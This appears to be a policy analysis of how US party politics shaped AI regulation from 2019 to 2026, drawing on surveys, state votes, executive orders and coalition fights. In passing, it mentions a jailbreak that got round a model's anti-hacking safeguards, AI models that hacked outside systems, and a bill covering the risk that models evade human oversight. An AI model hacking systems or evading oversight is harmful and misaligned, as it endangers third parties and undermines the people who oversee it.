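Larger surveys of county, city and township officials covered both forecasts and policies, so they are more directly relevant to the scenario account. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it.

Officials rated their support for policies from −2 to 2, and rated AI's likely effects between 2025 and 2050 on a similar scale. The researchers estimated how answers varied with party, controlling for age, sex, education, race and the kind of place an official represented. They coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the difference between a Democrat and a Republican is twice the party coefficient. The table shows some of these differences for 2022.

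| Policy or expected effect | Party coefficient | Republicans minus Democrats | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | −0.859 | −1.72 | Yes |
| Higher corporate income taxes | −0.659 | −1.32 | Yes |
| Government regulation of AI in general | −0.363 | −0.73 | Yes |
| Rules to make AI safe, robust and fair | −0.307 | −0.61 | Yes |
| Stricter data privacy rules | −0.186 | −0.37 | No |
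| Ban on facial recognition by police | −0.131 | −0.26 | No |
| AI will improve quality of life | −0.161 | −0.32 | Yes |
| AI will increase the number of local jobs | −0.037 | −0.07 | No |
| AI will increase surveillance | +0.030 | +0.06 | No |

The biggest gaps were on taxes and welfare, which divided the parties long before AI became a political issue. Across all policies, the party coefficient was −0.400, or a difference of 0.80 between Republicans and Democrats. The two parties' forecasts were much closer. Where they differed significantly, Republicans were more pessimistic, expecting AI to do less for physical health and quality of life, yet they wanted less regulation.

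Roniger found the same combination among Republicans in her experiment. Doubts about whether rules work or about their cost could explain it, but the survey of officials didn't measure either.

Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It went from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, which halved the gap from 32 points to 16. The regression has the same pattern. Leaving out the other variables, it is

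support = a − 0.363 × party + 0.374 × year + 0.142 × party × year

where the year is 0 for 2022 and 1 for 2023. The difference between Republicans and Democrats was therefore 2 × (−0.363), or −0.73, in 2022 and 2 × (−0.363 + 0.142), or −0.44, in 2023. The change in the gap was not statistically significant, so it could be chance.

Republicans became more supportive of government regulation while Joe Biden was president. That increase would be hard to explain if their support depended mainly on who would run the regulators.

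Support for regulation rose after ChatGPT's release, but the evidence on whether officials' expectations about AI's effects also changed depends on how Hatz and colleagues handled "I don't know" answers. The main analysis counted these answers as neutral and found no significant change, which would suggest that new expectations do not explain the rise in support. When the researchers instead treated the answers as missing and estimated them from the rest of the data, officials in 2023 were significantly more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy and democracy.

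Answers to a broader question also suggest a change, with the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rising from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT may also have convinced some officials that effects they already expected would arrive sooner. An official who moved a forecast of job losses from 2045 to 2028 would have had no reason to change an answer about the whole period from 2025 to 2050, but good reason to want rules earlier.

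Like most of the public polls, the two surveys reached different people, so they can't show which belief changed first. More than half of the officials said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and most thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Their answers may be less settled than those of legislators who are considering a bill.

### How legislators voted

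In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied more than 1,700 individual votes from 32 roll calls on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. The parties were relatively little divided in early votes on AI, but the division then grew faster than on other subjects. By 2022, the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall.

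That trend is based on only about eight roll calls a year, so a handful of bills could have produced it. The formula for the index of party division also probably contains a misprint, because as printed it gives a score of zero when every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no.

In a separate analysis in the same paper, Parinandi and colleagues sorted the bills without using the index. They separated consumer protection bills, which protected the public from misuse of AI, including discrimination, from bills that did something else, usually promoting economic development. They estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting for a consumer protection bill and a Republican an 84% chance. Votes on the other bills didn't clearly differ by party or ideology.

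The 16-point difference is real but modest, since most Republicans still voted yes. Final votes probably make the parties seem to agree with each other more than they do, because bills that get that far usually pass. A bill that Republicans blocked in committee would not appear in the data.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of party from that of ideology. Conservatives were less likely than liberals to support consumer protection bills, and Republicans were less likely than Democrats to support them even after the researchers controlled for ideology. This suggests that party loyalty had some separate influence. But the ideology scores come largely from legislators' votes on other bills, which party leaders also influence. Few Republican legislators are as liberal as a typical Democrat, so there are few legislators from different parties with similar ideologies to compare.

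The passage of AI laws depended less clearly on party. Between 2018 and 2022, state legislatures considered 181 AI bills and enacted 27. States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt a law, but the evidence was weak, and a legislature's average ideology made no clear difference. States were less likely to adopt a law when unemployment or inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators didn't want to look indifferent to workers by taking up a technology that many people expected to destroy jobs. The result for inflation is shaky because they used the national rate, which has only one value a year, so the apparent effect could come from anything else that happened that year.

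### Party loyalty or sincere ideology

In the surveys and votes, party differences tend to be small on AI in general and larger on concrete proposals that touch older disputes about race, taxes, policing or business regulation. Party loyalty could produce this pattern, because a legislator who does not know her party's position on algorithms still knows its position on a discrimination bill that civil rights groups support and insurers oppose. Sincere ideology could also produce it, because a legislator who has long argued that markets punish unfair insurers would apply the same argument to an insurer that uses AI.

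The Colorado votes fit an ideological explanation better than one based on reflexive party loyalty. Republicans did not unite against both bills, as they would have if they simply opposed whatever AI rules a Democratic legislature wanted. National leaders had not yet given legislators clear party cues on AI at the time, so state politicians mostly had to work out for themselves which of their existing commitments applied.

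Loyalty and ideology affect lawmakers' votes differently once a leader takes a position. If Trump endorsed an insurance bill like Colorado's, a loyal Republican would reconsider it, while a committed free-marketeer would still vote no. Neither the surveys nor the case studies include such an endorsement.

### Bills and laws since 2023

Later research covers many more bills but provides less detail about individual legislators. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 state AI bills using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. They found many AI bills in Democratic-leaning states with young populations and in rich states with Democratic governors. They found few in Republican-leaning states, poorer states with older populations, and states with older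 populations and Republican governors.

Denford and colleagues conclude that states face an ideological barrier and a material one. Hawaii and Maine help show why the material barrier matters. Both often elect Democrats, but they fall into the older, poorer group with few AI bills, which an analysis of party alone would miss. However, bill counts are an imperfect measure of support, because introducing a bill is easy and one enthusiastic legislator can introduce several that nobody else supports.

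Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* reports that bills on "responsible governance" passed at the highest rate of any group, 38.6% (44 of 114). The researchers suspect that these bills met little ideological resistance because they mostly set up ordinary government structures. This explanation fits the earlier case studies, in which modest rules drew support from both parties.

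*Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) makes a stronger claim for agreement. It counts 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and argues that they reflect similar concerns across the country. Thirty-eight states passed laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). Several Republican states have also regulated private companies. Texas prohibits chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and Utah makes mental health chatbots disclose that they are not human.

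However, the count of 276 laws includes 43 budget laws, and only 33 of the laws, in 12 states, contain rules specifically for companies that develop AI or organizations that use it. Agreement is therefore widest on subjects such as fake sexual images and much narrower on duties for the AI industry. Hayden wrote the memo for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes broad preemption.

Tennessee may offer a newer example of the alliance that passed Idaho's bill. Its 2024 ELVIS Act legally protected people from unauthorized copies of their voices, which matters a great deal to the state's music industry. A Republican legislator could support it as a defense of local business against AI companies without favoring regulation in general.

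Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, which draws on bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, finds that Republicans generally favored minimal regulation and economic growth, while Democrats favored earlier rules with ethical safeguards. Hayden's findings are compatible with this if the parties agree on a short list of harms but disagree about how far regulation should go beyond it.

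These later studies count bills and laws, so they can't show whether individual Republicans have become less willing to vote for AI rules. Researchers could find out by extending the vote analysis past 2022 and comparing votes before and after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The order gave Republican legislators a party cue that Idaho Republicans did not have in 2019. If their support for similar chatbot bills fell sharply in the 2026 sessions, and fell most among Trump's closest allies, loyalty would explain the drop better than a long-held belief in small government.

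## The public record: how party leaders changed position on AI, 2023 to 2026

Trump has given Republicans conflicting cues on AI by removing federal AI controls in his first year back in office and adding some in his second. The timing of such changes offers some evidence about their causes. A leader who changed position just after AI became much more capable may have been acting on a new forecast, but politics is the more likely explanation if only the party in power, its donors or the polls had changed.

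### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed his main executive order on AI in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the government and share their safety test results. The order also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a powerful model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Adam Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, describes these as the order's two main kinds of regulation. Neither let the government block a model's release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill later used the same computing threshold but made testing a condition of release.

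Biden's order fits the scenario account fairly well. AI had just become much more capable, and he had no obvious partisan reason to act, since Republicans were even more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023.

Trump campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation," and he revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The presidency had changed parties in the meantime, but AI had not become weaker or easier to control. The Republicans also had new donors, including Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had endorsed Trump in July 2024. Donors don't fully explain the revocation, because Elon Musk, who spent far more to elect Trump, had supported a California bill on safety testing that summer.

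Neither president had changed his mind, so the revocation is weak evidence about what makes leaders change theirs. It did give Republicans a party cue, because a voter who had never heard of the 10²⁶ threshold learned that the rule was Biden's and that Trump thought it dangerous.

### How "safety" became a partisan word

Biden's order covered both catastrophic risks and discrimination, so conservatives who disliked the provisions on discrimination had a reason to distrust those on catastrophic risks. Republican leaders soon treated all of "AI safety" as a Democratic cause. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety." The AI Safety Institute had tested models under Biden. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

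The Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing center but kept the center's testing work. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out in May 2026 that the center was still testing models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving it access before release since 2024. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it says the administration spent its first year dismantling every meaningful safety effort that Biden's had built.

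The word also became associated with particular people. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman." But most Republican voters ranked safety above innovation in September 2026, so the effort to make safety a Democratic concern seems to have worked much better on politicians than on voters.

### The order against state laws

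In December 2025, Trump ordered the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws. The Senate had already rejected a moratorium on such laws. Most polls showed that voters opposed blocking them, and AI models had improved for another year, so neither public opinion nor AI's abilities can easily explain the order.

Pressure from industry explains the order better than partisanship does. The investors behind Leading the Future wanted one federal law, and the order was poorly suited to a purely partisan fight because Republican-led Texas and Utah had passed AI laws too. But the timing is also consistent with a sincere belief in deregulation. States were passing more AI laws every year, so someone who thought conflicting rules were costly would have seen C, the cost term in the threshold formula, rising.

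### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it, according to Axios, and the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. The Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that same week.

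*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing of the order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the draft with the order Trump signed on June 2. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30, so they got about four-fifths of the reduction they wanted.

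Under the order, which the White House published in full, the National Security Agency runs classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, and its director decides whether the model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model." The developer can then give the government early access and work with it to choose the trusted partners who see the model next. This gives the partners time to repair their systems before attackers can use the same abilities. The order also calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and for help to rural hospitals and community banks.

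The order is about "security" and doesn't contain the word "safety." It credits Trump with slashing the constraints that "the prior administration" imposed.

*AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* suggests that Trump's June order departs from his December order, while the law firm Lathrop GPM thinks it builds on the earlier one. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a president can want Washington rather than the states to regulate AI and also want Washington to do very little. Even so, the June process, which the Federation of American Scientists calls the first federal review framework for frontier models, came sixteen months after Trump revoked a reporting rule.

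### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Fable 5 was the public version of the more capable Mythos 5 and had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Amazon told the government about a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the ban covered its own foreign employees and that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

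The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) likewise said that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

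Anthropic said the government had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find them. The company argued the same standard would stop every frontier developer from releasing anything. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair law, so its objection was to how officials had used the power.

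The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

### A license in all but name

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a think tank article published by Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system, in which companies need permission even though no law requires it. The article argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the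 public can use it.

A voluntary request can work like a license if refusing looks risky enough. A company that cares only about money will agree to a delay if

q × W > D

where q is the chance that the government forces the model off the market if the company refuses, W is the cost of such a withdrawal and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a withdrawal would cost $500 million and a delay $50 million. The company should agree if q is above 10%. Before June 12 it might have put q at 2%, for an expected loss of $10 million, and refused. If the Anthropic case raised its estimate to 30%, the expected loss from refusing became $150 million. The law didn't change, but the sensible answer did. As one person told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), "Companies will not screw with the White House."

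OpenAI might have agreed anyway. In May, before any model had disappeared, people at the leading companies were already telling reporters they were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures. This suggests q was never close to zero.

The administration has kept its criteria secret, unlike those for an ordinary license. It finished the framework for early access in August but declined to release it. Conner notes that outsiders can't tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Trump in a letter to publish the framework.

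This wasn't what the industry's donors had paid for. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and that some of its members now missed Biden's rules. Donor influence may have softened the June order, but it can't explain why the order was issued.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29, after a series of incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems, Trump gathered the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, he signed an order telling agencies to call AI "super intelligence." The one-page accord, which Trump described as "morally binding," calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves room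 for later laws.

Several possible causes coincided. The incidents gave people new evidence of danger, voters increasingly wanted regulation, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The president could have wanted the ceremony out of concern about the danger or merely out of political caution.

Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of Trump's AI task force, argues that fixed legislation would soon be obsolete. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Kupor and other officials think audits and reports made directly to boards could rival government oversight because they would have consequences under securities law. Presumably, a board that learned of a danger and hid it from investors could face lawsuits. That threat would probably work better on Google, whose shares trade publicly, than on OpenAI, which has postponed its stock market listing.

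On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed to deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, so the deadlines have no legal force, but in less than two years Trump had gone from revoking a reporting rule to setting dates for safety audits.

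### Why a deregulating government added controls

The events of 2026 are more informative than the revocation because the same president changed course in the middle of his term, with many of the same advisers. AI also changed, however, so the test is imperfect.

On the scenario reading, officials saw what Mythos could do and raised p, their estimate of the chance of harm. The timing supports this, since the White House began to consider vetting within weeks of the Mythos announcement, after fifteen months of opposing almost anything like it. The first controls also dealt with hacking, which the new models were especially good at. Trump kept C low by making the review voluntary and cutting it to 30 days. Brennan Center (2026) describes the June order as an attempt to reconcile opposition to regulation with a risk too serious to ignore.

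One reading is that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models, and had labeled it a "supply chain risk." Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* shows how hostile the administration's language had become by June. An official told Axios that no other company's models were a national security threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set, although Axios had reported in May that GPT-5.5 matched the first Mythos. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that it was hard to tell whether the controls were a safety measure or an attempt to crush Anthropic.

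There is also good evidence against a simple grudge. In the spring the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the Pentagon's label and use Anthropic's new models. The warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, which had little reason to invent a pretext for shutting it down. The administration's factions also didn't divide the way a grudge would predict. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, favored some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of it. Michael was one of the officials with the most reason to resent Anthropic, because his department was fighting the company in court.

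The government's treatment of OpenAI is the best clue to whether real fear of the models or a grudge against Anthropic drove the withdrawal, but its value depends on how likely officials with a grudge were to restrict OpenAI too. Suppose the two motives start out equally likely, and officials who feared the models would have restricted GPT-5.6 with 80% probability. If officials with a grudge would have done so with only 20% probability, the restriction has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability of real fear from 50% to 80%. But officials with a grudge might also have restricted OpenAI to look fair. If that made their probability of restricting it 50%, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the probability of real fear rises only to about 62%.

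On the national security reading, the administration cared less about AI itself than about who might get hold of it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a concern that an organization linked to China had gained access to Mythos. China might have used the model for hacking or copied it through distillation, training a new model on an existing model's answers. This reading would explain why the letter singled out foreign nationals and why the June order put the National Security Agency in charge of testing. A security rationale would also let Republicans adopt controls without giving up their doctrine, since they have long treated defense as a proper job for government.

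But the ban applied to allies as well as to China, and it disrupted the administration's own program for selling American AI abroad, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) explains. In Transformer's view, officials wanted to take the model offline for everyone and used export controls because those were the powers they had.

Fear of Chinese hackers also rests on a forecast, so the national security reading is a version of the scenario account that focuses on one danger. The two differ over dangers that don't involve a foreign enemy. The September accord followed incidents in which American companies' own models had hacked other systems, which suggests that the administration's concern had broadened somewhat by then.

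Partisanship may have mattered more for the policy's name than for its content. Trump could accept government review of frontier models once it was no longer Biden's policy and no longer had "safety" in its name. The scenario reading, with hacking as the danger, best explains why the administration turned to oversight, while the personal reading more plausibly explains its abrupt treatment of Anthropic.

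### Whether Republicans and Democrats followed

If Republican politicians mainly follow Trump, they should have become more supportive of oversight after June 2. Some repeated his reasons. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned in its summary of the order that AI models could find unknown flaws and carry out complex attacks with little human help.

Other Republicans had acted before Trump. Hawley proposed mandatory testing in 2025. Jay Obernolte's draft bill on audits, written with Lori Trahan, is timestamped 9:26 a.m. on June 2 in the copy from the US House of Representatives (2026). Trump signed his order the same day, so Obernolte can't have written the bill in response, though he may have known the order was coming.

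Free-market conservatives also raised objections. In May the James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations. The forced withdrawal in June was the sort of thing the institute had warned about. It preferred that companies voluntarily share new models with the government a few weeks before release, which is close to what the order's text provides.

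There is little sign that Republican voters followed Trump's change of position. In June most of them already supported required safety tests, a stronger measure than any Trump has proposed. In September, after the order and the withdrawal, many still thought he put innovation ahead of safety. No poll has asked the same Republicans about testing both before April and after June, so a small shift could have gone unnoticed. But on this issue Trump seems to have moved toward his voters, the reverse of the pattern Lenz found in most of his panels.

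Democrats had the opposite temptation, to reject government review because Trump was now doing it, but their allies mostly didn't. Three days after the June order, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) praised the order's structure but criticized it for not being mandatory. After the withdrawal, the Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure and judicial review.

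Conner objects to Trump holding this power in secret. He imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. He expects less from the rule because he distrusts the people who would enforce it. His distrust could be partisan, or it could be a fair response to an administration that punishes its opponents. Conner says that no president should have sole control over releases. His response to a future Democratic president who kept the framework secret would test whether he applies that principle to both parties.

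### What would reveal the motives

The government hasn't published the most useful evidence. Its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Much of the other evidence comes from unnamed officials, who have their own reasons for talking to reporters.

The classified test results would help most. The scenario reading would look much stronger if Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both crossed a threshold that officials had set in advance and GPT-5.5 did not, but the personal reading would look much stronger if officials set the threshold after deciding to act against Anthropic. Messages between the White House, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department in the week before June 12 could show whether anyone mentioned the military dispute. The Center for American Progress wants the next Congress to hold hearings if this one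 won't. Democrats will have the power to call them in January, though they will also have a partisan interest in the findings.

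## Case histories of coalitions for and against AI rules

A president can add AI controls with a signature, as Trump did in June 2026, but passing a law takes votes from legislators who may agree on little else. The advocacy coalition framework is a theory of how such alliances form and why some last. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the late 1980s to explain policy disputes lasting a decade or more.

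The framework sorts beliefs by how hard they are to change. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far to trust government. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field. In AI, they cover how serious the danger is, whether government or the market should deal with it, and whether Washington or the states should lead. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the size of a fine or how many days a company has to report an incident.

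Allies who share policy core beliefs can stay together for years, and they will give up secondary points to protect those beliefs. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith reserved the word "coalition" for people who share such beliefs and coordinate their work. Politicians use it for any groups that work together on a policy, and many alliances over AI are coalitions only in this looser sense.

The same demand can be secondary for one ally and core for another. A safety campaigner may value state AI laws as a way to make frontier models safer and be willing to trade them for strong federal audits. A conservative who thinks states should govern themselves values state power for its own sake. The two could campaign together against federal preemption of those laws for months without noticing the difference.

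If policy core beliefs hold alliances together, people should ally with those who share their views on AI, whatever their party. If partisan commitment is stronger, they should side with their own party and turn down useful partners from the other party.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main budget package. Organized opposition mostly began after the House passed the bill. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights.

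Other opponents had different reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, favored light regulation but objected that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from harmful uses of AI and would not meet again for two years. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a popular podcast, objected to leaving "tech bros" without rules for a decade. Union leaders and left-wing senators such as Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders were also opposed. AI safety groups wanted to protect the states' power to regulate because Congress had passed no law on frontier AI.

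Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, wrote congressional leaders a letter that 16 other governors signed. The governors endorsed the budget bill and Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" before rejecting the moratorium, allowing Republicans to oppose one clause without opposing the president.

Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, tried to save it by negotiating a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that shortened it from ten years to five and exempted some state laws. In the framework's terms, Cruz was offering concessions on secondary matters to people who objected to the principle. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, the deal collapsed, and Blackburn joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

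That vote makes the opposition look larger than it was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone realized at about one in the morning that the moratorium lacked the votes. After that, even Cruz had little to gain by voting to keep it.

The opponents needed only four Republican senators to defeat the moratorium if every Democrat voted no. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and a budget bill needs only a simple majority, with the vice president breaking ties. Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had rebelled, and Blackburn was the fourth. To pass an ordinary bill of their own, the opponents would have needed 13 Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster, then a House majority and Trump's signature.

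The moratorium fight is evidence against a simple version of the partisan account, since so many Republicans opposed a clause their own leaders in Congress had proposed. But this was easy for them, because removing the clause didn't endanger the rest of Trump's bill. Republicans faced a harder test later in 2025, when supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Tech Times reports that this attempt also failed, although Trump had publicly endorsed preemption by then. Senate Democrats could have blocked a defense bill by themselves, however, so the failure doesn't show how many Republicans would have defied him.

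### The split on the right

Woolf describes the fight over the moratorium as one of several between the Tech Right, in which he includes Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, and populists such as Bannon, Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The two sides had already fought over H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Before Trump took office, the activist Laura Loomer attacked him for choosing Sriram Krishnan as an AI adviser.

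Some of the populists' objections are religious. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of the most "blasphemous endeavors" imaginable. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks that opposition on the right is fundamentally about "man's place in the cosmos." These are deep core beliefs, so the investors can't win these populists over by arguing about losing to China or by offering an exemption for child safety.

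The technology investors also bring few voters, a weakness that their money hides. Leicht points out in *The Devil You Know* that Christian conservatives bring voters in states that Republicans need, while software engineers are few and live mostly in California. The Tech Right offered Trump expertise and campaign money, and in return got a large say over subjects that few voters cared about. This arrangement worked for cryptocurrency, but it was always going to work less well for AI once voters connected it with their jobs, children and electric bills.

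David Sacks spent much of his time as Trump's adviser attacking effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has funded much AI safety work. They seem an odd target, since most of them like technology far more than Bannon does, but Leicht explains that attacking them was safe because no Republican senator belongs to the movement. If Sacks had dismissed fears about jobs or children in the same tone, he would have started a fight with powerful members of his own party.

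Leicht also mentions old feuds within Silicon Valley and mistakes by the safety movement, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. But if he is even partly right, Sacks chose his enemies more by party than by how much they disagreed with him about AI, which the advocacy coalition framework would not predict.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, with two more members of each party, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that revived preemption as one half of a bargain. They argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

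The draft applied its strictest rules to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call reports that each would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. The plan had to cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that one could evade human oversight. Twice a year, a private auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check whether the company was complying. The center would get $100 million a year for three years.

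In exchange, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that California would lose a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized," a milder-sounding word than "preempted," but the draft did not distinguish between the two.

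Almost every organized group objected to some part of the draft. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, liked the general effort but thought the audits too aggressive and worried about trade secrets. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already started running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. Steinhauser praised the sections on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought state laws did more for children and consumers than the draft did.

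House Democrats' own Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy had spent months consulting many of the same organizations. On the day the draft was released, the commission said in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment." Rivalry may have played a part. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that neither Obernolte nor Trahan had a leadership post on the committee that would handle the bill. Republicans had little reason to defend the draft, since the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports.

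### Why blocking is easier than writing

Allies trying to defeat a bill only have to prefer the current situation to it. Writing a bill together is harder, because they must find a single text that each of them prefers to the current situation. A child safety group might want companies to be liable for what chatbots tell teenagers, a union might want protection against layoffs, and a safety group might want audits. The conservative who joined them to defend states' rights will see a bill with all of these provisions as a vast expansion of federal power, but the others have no reason to support a bill without them.

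Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the alliance the safety movement joined to defeat the moratorium limited what the movement could later support. The alliance stretched from Democratic activists to right-wing populists. It was very good at blocking proposals, but most of its members would never give up state laws in return for audits of frontier models. So when Obernolte and Trahan offered that exchange, the leading safety groups campaigned against it. One of ARI's advertisements ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children and left out the draft's safety provisions.

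Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he concedes that the safety groups also had a reasonable bet in mind. They expected AI to become more important to voters and a better deal to follow. Some invented numbers show what the bet depends on. Suppose a safety group values the existing state laws at 20, the draft at 40 and a stronger federal law at 100. If π is the chance that rejecting the draft leads to the stronger law, and the state laws survive otherwise, waiting is worth

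100π + 20(1 − π) = 20 + 80π

This is more than 40 if π is above 25%. If waiting also subtracts 10, because companies release more models without audits in the meantime, π has to be above 37.5%.

A union might do the same calculation but value the state laws at 50, because they protect workers in ways the draft doesn't. It should then reject the draft even if it sees no chance of a stronger law. A safety group and a union can therefore campaign together against the same bill, the safety group because it expects a stronger one and the union because it never wanted to give up the state laws. They would discover this difference only when a stronger bill was offered.

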